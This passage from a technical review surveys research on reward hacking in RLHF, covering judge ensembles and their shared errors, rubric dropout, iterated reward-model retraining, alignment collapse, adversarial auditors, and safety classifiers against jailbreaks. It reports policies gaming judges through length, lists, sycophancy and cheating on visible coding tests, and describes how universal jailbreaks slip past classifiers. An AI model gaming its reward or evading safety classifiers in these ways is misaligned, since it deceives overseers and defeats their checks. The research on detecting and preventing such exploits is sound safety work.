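The plain mean did worse because the policy could gain by exploiting errors in only some of the judges. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance among the judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The penalty discouraged outputs on which the judges disagreed, but it could not discourage outputs that they all overrated.

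Eisenstein and colleagues tested for such shared errors using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose five members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose five members came from separate pretraining runs.

Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. This suggested that combining the models would help, and it did. The table shows how often the selected output beat the starting policy's output, according to a larger reward model.

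| Judge (3 billion parameters) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which did about as well as any other rule. With the minimum instead, the best ensemble's win rate on summaries was 88.3%.

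Even the more varied ensembles sometimes failed under reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder against a judge. In summarization with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the gold reward from −0.34 to −0.82 for the ensemble whose members had different pretraining. For single models it fell further, from −0.46 to −1.78.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found tricks that worked on every member of an ensemble. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the preference data were lists. After a policy was trained against an ensemble, about half of its replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault. The researchers think that reward models trained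 on the same data tend to make the same wrong guesses about outputs unlike that data.

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues could not detect errors that the proxies shared with the gold model. The choice of gold judge also affected how much reward hacking Eisenstein and colleagues detected. The larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, detected less than PaLM-2, a language model that had not.

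### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

The effective number of judges, n_eff, measures how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose the errors of k judges have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of their mean is then σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

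The nine language models that Kohli tested had an error correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would bring this figure closer to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never above it. The first five models already provide about 1.96.

Kohli's judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators served as the gold label. If the judges had kept the same error patterns but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a set of preference comparisons, the best member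 beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but developers would need gold labels to identify that member.

Even when the panel was unanimous, as it was on 319 pairs, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Better voting rules hardly helped, as the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456. Human errors overlap too, but by a rougher estimate, ten annotators were worth four to six independent ones.

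Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less correlation among the errors of weaker judges. They made ten judges by prompting five open-weight models in two ways each. On preference comparisons with known answers, the error correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. The next table compares panels on 400 of these comparisons, with each model prompted in only one way.

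| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The frontier models made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. Choosing models from different companies didn't reduce this correlation, which averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Kohli likewise found that the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60.

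The errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel combining both had the highest effective number of judges, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest models. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding independent judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

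Both studies measured errors on fixed data, and neither trained a policy against its panel. When a policy is trained against a panel, the average correlation between the judges' errors on ordinary outputs may matter less than whether some kind of output fools the whole panel, because the policy can learn to produce that kind. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. A high n_eff therefore doesn't guarantee that a panel is hard to exploit.

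For best-of-K sampling, Afrin and Shihab limit how much a panel can overrate the answer it selects. If v is the variance of the mean score's error and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the average overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant bias for the prompt. As a rough illustration, a panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges lowers this limit by about a third, whereas nine independent judges would lower it by two-thirds. Choosing the best of about 23,000 answers with the panel has the same limit as choosing the best of 100 with one judge. The result covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors continue to meet the same condition as the search adapts. A policy learning to find the judges' mistakes may well violate that condition.

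### Training against several language models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on grade-school mathematics problems with four judges. Three were frozen models from other developers, and the fourth was the policy itself, which changed during training. Each judge read a solution without a reference answer and was asked whether the solution's answer was correct. The reward was the average log-probability of answering "Yes".

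This rule is stricter than averaging the probabilities. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average probability is about 75%, but the average log-probability corresponds to only 31%. Even so, the policy's accuracy rose at first and later collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had when the policy alone judged its answers. In that earlier run, the policy learned to repeat its answer and to assert that the answer was the only logical conclusion. With four judges, it again found stock patterns of reasoning that most of them accepted.

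A small amount of outside information worked better than three extra judges. When the researchers showed a single judge the correct answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This fits the proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal their shared errors.

An ensemble can also discard outputs on which its judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* with a method called RaRE, which uses two judges to score answers against a rubric. If the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average for its GRPO group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. For medical questions, the threshold was 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

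RaRE can also account for each judge's confidence. It computes a judge's score as the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and gives more weight to judges whose probabilities are concentrated on one rating. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers.

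| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence and dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

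The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed raised the score to 0.347, above the best single judge's 0.339, but this lead is small and the 95% intervals overlap. RaRE's lead, with a score of 0.364, is clearer, and it also ranked first when a model from another family graded the answers. The intervals account for variation in the test prompts but not between training runs.

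The results also depended heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without dropping any answers, 0.273 when it dropped 2%, 0.330 when it dropped 5%, and 0.301 when it dropped 9%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score so much, so chance differences between runs may be large. The researchers also chose the threshold on prompts that were part of the final test, which may have favoured their method. With ordinary whole-number ratings, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.295 even with dropping.

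On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406. This difference is less than one question on the test half of about 99 questions, and it wasn't statistically significant across five training runs.

Dropping disagreements doesn't remove preferences that both judges share. Liu and colleagues reported answer lengths for four single judges, and with each one the policy's average answer grew from 1,610 characters to at least 3,016. The method can also discard useful warnings. If one judge correctly flags a dangerous answer and the other doesn't, the policy gets no penalty, whereas taking the minimum of their scores would lower its reward.

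### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", also recur across many prompts, so a single template can earn credit on all those prompts. Yang and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step. They ignored the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so the scores remained comparable. The judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so the method required no extra judging.

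The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train Qwen3 policies of three sizes. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided gold scores on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

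Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, but it helped afterwards. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, by the share of criteria dropped.

| Policy size | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

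The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but dropout only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter science policy still lost 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. In longer runs of two full passes through the data, the policies trained with 50% dropout stayed ahead of those trained without it.

The decline may have continued because a trick that fools the judge on one criterion still raises the reward on average, even with dropout. If each criterion has the same chance of being dropped, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling largely cancels this. Dropout does change how much the reward varies from step to step. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. With 50% dropout, both leads average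 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows learning of narrow tricks more than learning of broad improvements, though they haven't established that this is the cause.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant therefore groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole. In the main comparison, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

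Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and the one setting that the researchers repeated gave quite different scores. The 3-point gain in medicine came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without it. A second run with the same dropout settings scored only 23.1. The 2.8-point advantage for dropping whole groups is measured against this weaker second run. In the earlier pair of runs, dropping whole groups scored 25.1, 1.1 points lower than dropping criteria individually. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at all three policy sizes and both dropout rates.

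Dropping too much of the rubric removes the guidance it provides. With 60% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy averaged 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 it reached with the full rubric. The researchers also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished a policy's answers from one another. That lowered the score to 27.0, perhaps because it increased the reward for the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

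## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Ensembles and randomly shortened rubrics can slow exploitation, but they give the judges no new information about the outputs that training produces. Developers can supply that information by labelling the policy's current answers and retraining the judge on them. Repeating this process during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is called iterated RLHF.

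### One refresh cycle

Each cycle has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Ask annotators which answer in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the judge on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the retrained judge, then start again.

Retraining lets the judge learn from the kinds of outputs it has to score. The policy's exploitation of the judge also makes the judge's errors easier to find. Suppose a flaw that the judge always misses appears in 2% of the starting policy's answers, and training has raised this to 16%. Among 1,000 fresh answers, about 160 now have the flaw instead of 20, so annotators who recognize it will mark it down often enough for the judge to learn to penalize it. Retraining won't help if the annotators like the flaw.

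Retraining also has to happen quickly. Wang's small policies began exploiting their judges within a few thousand answers, so a judge can be out of date before annotators finish a new batch of labels. Each cycle also requires new labels and two more training runs. If developers keep all their data, training the judge takes longer each time. With 1,000 new comparisons per cycle, the judge trains on 1,000 comparisons in the first cycle, 2,000 in the second, 3,000 in the third and 4,000 in the fourth. That is 10,000 comparisons processed in total, though only 4,000 were labeled.

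Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that labels on a policy's current answers improve it much more than labels on old ones. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the human annotators. One method labelled only the starting policy's answers and fitted the judge once. Another retrained the judge and policy from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both slightly after every 64. With the same number of labels, both updating methods produced much better policies than the fixed-judge method. The researchers used the simulator to pick the best checkpoint from the fixed-judge run, so its lower score isn't simply the result of training for too long.

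Their best method also chose which answers to label. It sampled sixteen answers per prompt and requested a label for the pair on which 100 small networks, attached to the judge, disagreed most about which answer would win. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the result that the fixed judge reached with 200,000. The simulator supplied both the labels and the final win rates, so its errors would have gone unnoticed, as with any gold model.

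Frequent updates don't guarantee stable training. In the same experiments, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal in these methods is the judge's predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. An answer that will probably lose therefore gets a negative signal. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal, but they did not establish whether reward hacking had caused the collapse.

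### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether retraining the reward model eliminates overoptimization or only postpones it. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for research on human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human annotators. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

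They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a sample of constant size from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| Judge | Newest judge, the mean or minimum of all judges' scores, or one judge with averaged parameters | Little difference with the smaller judges |
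| Policy | Restart from the original policy, continue from the latest one, or start in between | Restart |

When the policy restarted each round, retraining the reward model helped no matter how the researchers combined the data. Beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, first-round policies had gold scores below zero, while fourth-round policies still had positive ones. Keeping all past data gave the highest scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

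Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The researchers also compared the full distributions of the judge's and the gold model's scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

Keeping the comparisons from every round also gave the judge more data, which makes the result harder to interpret. By the fourth round, that judge had been trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the judge trained only on the newest round had been trained on 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the extra data alone could explain much of the advantage. But the judge trained on the newest 1,000 comparisons also beat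 the first-round judge, which had the same amount of data, so fresh data helped too.

Policies that had overoptimized were hard to recover. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted from the original improved every round, with data sampled in the same way. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which leaves later training little to learn from. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady gains on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

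Restarting avoids this problem but discards what the policy has learned, except what it can relearn from the new judge. Some alternatives were more competitive with larger judges. With 160-million-parameter judges, taking the mean or minimum of the successive judges' scores did nearly as well by round four as keeping all the data, and starting from mixed parameters also worked better. Even at this small scale, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for each seed, plus about 18 hours to evaluate the checkpoints with the gold model.

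### How retraining can settle on a mistake

Ideally, the cycle would reach a judge that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of a policy optimized against it. Wolf and colleagues point out that a known theorem guarantees rapid convergence to such a judge only if small changes to the judge cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. Even if the cycle converges, the resulting policy may be bad.

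A made-up example shows how. Suppose answers differ only in length s, measured in hundreds of words, and true quality is 4s − s², which peaks at 4 when s = 2. The judge can only give scores of the form w·s, so it can't learn that quality has a peak. Each refresh sets w so that the score equals true quality at the policy's current length. The policy maximizes this score minus 0.1s², a small penalty standing in for the KL penalty.

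At s = 2, the judge learns w = 2 and correctly gives the answer 4 points. But its formula adds 2 points for each further hundred words, while the penalty grows at a rate of only 0.4, so the policy writes longer answers. At s = 3, quality has fallen to 3 and w to 1, but extra length still adds more to the score than to the penalty. If the policy takes small steps between refreshes, it settles at about s = 3.33, where w and the penalty's rate of growth are both 0.67 and true quality is only 2.2.

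Further refreshes change nothing, because the judge is already exactly right about every answer the policy now writes. It misjudges shorter answers, which no longer appear in its training data, but an accuracy test on current outputs would miss this and give it a perfect score.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) call failures of this kind "alignment collapse". In one of their simulations, a linear judge scored 50-dimensional outputs, but only three dimensions affected true quality. The policy increasingly exploited the other 47, and its true quality fell despite continual retraining of the judge. They also describe a version of the problem in which each retraining corrects the judge in the region the policy was exploiting, but the policy has already moved to another region where the judge is unreliable.

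### The policy's influence on the next judge

Gauthier and colleagues analyse the cycle as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes its best response. The leader can choose its move with that response in mind. Here the leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model, with parameters φ. If L is the reward model's training loss on the policy's outputs, its best response is

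φ*(θ) = the value of φ that minimizes L(θ, φ).

Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average proxy reward minus its KL penalty. The leader's true objective is J(θ, φ*(θ)), because changing the policy also changes the next judge. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary iterated RLHF uses only the first part, which treats the judge as fixed. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how the policy's outputs change the next judge and how that judge's scores then affect the policy's reward.

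In the length example, J = w·s − 0.1s², and retraining sets w = 4 − s. The first part of the gradient is w − 0.2s, or 4 − 1.2s, which is zero at s = 3.33. The second part is s × (−1), because each unit of extra length lowers the next judge's w by one. The full gradient is therefore 4 − 2.2s, which is zero at about s = 1.82. True quality there is 3.97, close to the maximum of 4.

The same calculation can be written as a reward for each individual output y to a prompt x:

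effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

Here r is the proxy reward. The vector I is the output's influence, the change in the judge's parameters if that output gets slightly more weight in the next training set. It equals −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the judge's loss on the output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The vector g is the direction in the judge's parameter space that would raise the average score of the policy's outputs fastest. The inner product of I and g is positive if training on this output would make the next judge score the policy's outputs higher on average.

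Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues leave it out. They also replace g with the gradient of the output's own score. If the judge learns by minimizing squared error, the correction becomes

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the output's true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive its score is to the judge's parameters. Training adds this correction, multiplied by a strength γ, to the proxy reward. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 1. An answer with a score of 5 but a true quality of 2 gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so it loses to an answer that has both a score and a true quality of 4.

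The simplified correction may also be safer than the exact one. The exact correction rewards any output that raises the next judge's scores for the policy's outputs overall, even if the higher scores are undeserved. A policy that optimized it could therefore gain by choosing outputs whose correct labels lead the judge to overrate other outputs. The simplified correction depends only on how training on an output would change that output's own score.

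The derivation assumes that the judge's loss has a single, well-behaved minimum. This assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints examined in the researchers' small neural-network experiment. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction from the exact formula at 93% of those checkpoints.

### Two corrections tested on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues tested two versions of their method, foresighted policy optimization, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight short candidate answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. The judge learned from one new comparison per prompt. A frozen copy of the original Llama model supplied the true preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each answer.

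The oracle correction used these true preferences to measure how much the judge overrated each candidate answer. The lookahead correction estimated the same error from how the judge's scores changed in its latest update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, for example, the judge was probably overrating it. The estimate had the correct sign about 93% of the time.

A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the oracle correction beat ordinary iterated RLHF in 63% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the lookahead correction beat it in 55%. But 374 of the lookahead comparisons were ties. Counting ties as half a win gives 61% for the oracle correction and 52.5% for lookahead.

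The oracle result required true preferences for all eight candidates. A developer who had those could choose the best answer directly, so the result doesn't show what is achievable in practice. The lookahead correction needs no extra labels, but its advantage is small and comes from a single training run. The "true preferences" also favoured answers to which the original Llama model assigned high probability, which is a weak substitute for human judgement.

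### Why the results differ

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining makes a judge more robust, while Gauthier and colleagues describe how retraining can fail. The findings differ partly because the two groups trained their judges differently. Wolf and colleagues retrained a whole language model from the same starting checkpoint each round. In their Llama experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained only the judge's final layer, which limited the errors it could correct.

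In their simulations, a judge with two hidden layers of 32 units led the policy to a poor result under ordinary iterated RLHF. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. The small judge also did much better when it kept training on every past sample. Keeping the latest 500 samples instead of the latest 50 did not reliably help, even though each iteration added only five. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping all past data, whereas the judge in the Llama experiment used each comparison once.

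The experiments also differed in which policy each round of training started from. Gauthier and colleagues always continued from the latest policy, the option under which policies failed to recover in the AlpacaFarm experiments.

The two studies also had different baselines. Wolf and colleagues compared later rounds with the first, in which the policy trained against a judge that had never been updated. Gauthier and colleagues compared their method with ordinary iterated RLHF and did not test a frozen judge in the Llama experiment. Their results therefore show that iterated RLHF can be improved, but not that it is worse than keeping the judge frozen. Together, the two studies support using a capable judge, keeping its old data when retraining it, and restarting the policy.

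### Refreshing without new labels

In all three studies, a gold model labelled the policy's new answers. Human labels would be slow and expensive to collect, so some methods don't use them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own answers by self-supervision. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that if the policy and judge adapt only to each other, they may converge on a new form of hacking that is harder to detect.

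In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. With the reward model frozen, the policy's score on a benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200. About 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

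The researchers then built a refreshed reward model. One language model had already listed the policy's bad habits, and another had used the list to check the policy's replies. Each new training pair set a reply with at least one of these habits against a reply that had none of them and that the old reward model had scored highly. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, without any new human judgement.

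Retraining the reward model mostly replaced the policy's old bad habits with new ones. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the policy trained against the new model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. This is unsurprising, because the old reward model had helped choose the preferred replies. If it had overrated some other feature, the new model could learn the same mistake.

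Penalizing bad habits during training worked better. Every five steps, a large language model checked 32 recent answers for bad habits that the frozen reward model was encouraging, and could add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checked every answer for the listed behaviours, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.80 at step 200. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, but a different grader, Kimi-K3, also gave the penalized policy a higher score at step 200, 4.06 to 3.54. Penalties also improved results with the refreshed reward model.

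The penalties act like partly retraining the reward model, because the total reward keeps changing with the policy. The method can only correct habits that the language models detect and classify as faults, and only after those habits have begun to spread.

### Training a detector against an adversary

Another approach is to search for the judge's errors before the main training run begins. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learned to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker received more reward when its answers scored highly and the Auditor failed to flag them. The researchers stored older exploits that the Auditor had missed, to keep it from forgetting them as the Hacker's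 exploits changed.

They then froze the Auditor and used it to train an ordinary policy. If the Auditor gives an answer a probability A of being genuine, the policy receives

reward × A^γ,

where γ was 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, while one with A = 0.2 keeps only 4%.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Cheating means exploiting visible tests on coding tasks instead of writing a general solution.

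| Training reward | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Reply length (tokens) | Cheating | Coding success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble of frozen reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
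| Frozen reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers removed much of the exploitation but lowered helpfulness by almost nine points. The Auditor reduced exploitation further and kept nearly all the helpfulness. Both methods learned from the same adversary, so the Auditor's lead doesn't come from a better supply of exploits.

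No annotator labelled the Hacker's answers. The examples of genuine quality were preferred answers from existing human data that also passed task-specific checks. The researchers selected exploits with a formula for finding answers that scored above the preferred one and differed from the rejected one in an unusual way, as measured by the reward model's internal activity. When they selected exploits with the task-specific checks instead, the results were about the same, with 37.2% sycophancy and 19.8% cheating. The missing labels therefore made little difference here, although the researchers already knew which three kinds of exploit they were looking for.

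An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit can help against another, but unevenly. In a transfer test, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average reply length from 347 to 178 tokens, but it reduced cheating only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The Auditor is also a static judge once the main training begins. Beigi and colleagues expect it to withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a model trained to evade it. A longer run, or a more capable policy than the Hacker, could still produce answers that the Auditor misses.

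### A judge that changes at every step

*CORE* (Su, Han et al., 2026) updates a judge throughout the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. The generator gradually turns noise into a compressed representation of a video, and the judge scores this representation before it is finished. Unlike GRPO, which uses only the scores, this training follows gradients through the judge. The generator therefore learns which small changes to its output would raise its score, and it can exploit the judge's errors very quickly. When the judge was frozen and nothing else constrained the generator, the videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

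A second term in the objective that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the damage. In one run with this term, the frozen judge's reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the benchmark's motion score fell from 68 to 28 and its image quality score from 68 to 64. By step 500, the judge was scoring generated videos well above real ones.

In CORE, the judge takes about ten training steps for each step of the generator. It learns to score a preferred real video above both a less preferred real video and the generator's latest output for the same prompt. Without the comparison between two real videos, the judge would learn to detect signs of artificial origin instead of poor quality. The preferences between real videos come from an existing dataset. Nobody evaluates the new outputs, which are automatically labeled as worse than the preferred real video. Those labels would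 become false if the generator began to produce better videos than the preferred real ones.

Updating the judge was not enough to prevent collapse. In an early version, the generator was always trained toward a fixed high score. Its average over six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 83.6 by step 300, then fell to 73.4 by step 750, when most of its videos barely moved. In CORE, the judge's score stops affecting the generator's training once a generated video scores as well as the matching real one. Another term keeps the judge's internal features for the two videos similar. CORE averaged 84.1 at step 600, compared with 80.6 at step 500 for a generator trained with a frozen judge.

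That comparison may overstate the benefit. An appendix lists two other runs with CORE's full objective, also at step 600, that average only 81.0 and 81.4 across the six measures, no better than the untrained generator. CORE also had less time to fail than the early version, whose lowest average came at step 750. The evidence that a frozen judge fails quickly under this kind of training is stronger than the evidence that a continually updated judge stays reliable.

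## Safety classifiers on deployed models

Developers often run a safety classifier alongside a deployed language model. This separate, usually much smaller model reads the user's prompt, the language model's reply or both, and scores how likely they are to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request, stops the reply partway or hands the request to a less capable model. Developers can retrain a small classifier far more often than the model it protects.

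A classifier can miss something harmful or flag something harmless, which is a false alarm. The false alarm rate has to be very low because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A classifier that catches 95% of the attacks and flags 0.1% of the harmless requests would stop 950 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Researchers therefore often fix the false alarm rate at a low value and compare how many attacks each classifier misses.

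The learner here is a person, or a program that a person runs, looking for a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model to give harmful help despite its safeguards. Attackers get less feedback than a policy in training, can lose their accounts, and make far fewer attempts. In the largest red-teaming campaign described below, which paid people to attack a system, participants sent 695,000 queries in total, about as many as the outputs judged in nine of the training runs by Lyu and colleagues.

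But attackers can share what they find. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests, so once one person discovers it, thousands of others can copy it.

### Judging the whole exchange

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers generated synthetic training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. One classifier checked prompts and another checked replies. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

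Further testing showed that classifiers that judge prompts and replies separately can miss harm that is clear only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the prompt and reply together as the model writes. This took 50% more compute than the old pair, so they also tried a two-stage version. A small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one, which decided what to block. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because its flags led only to a closer check.

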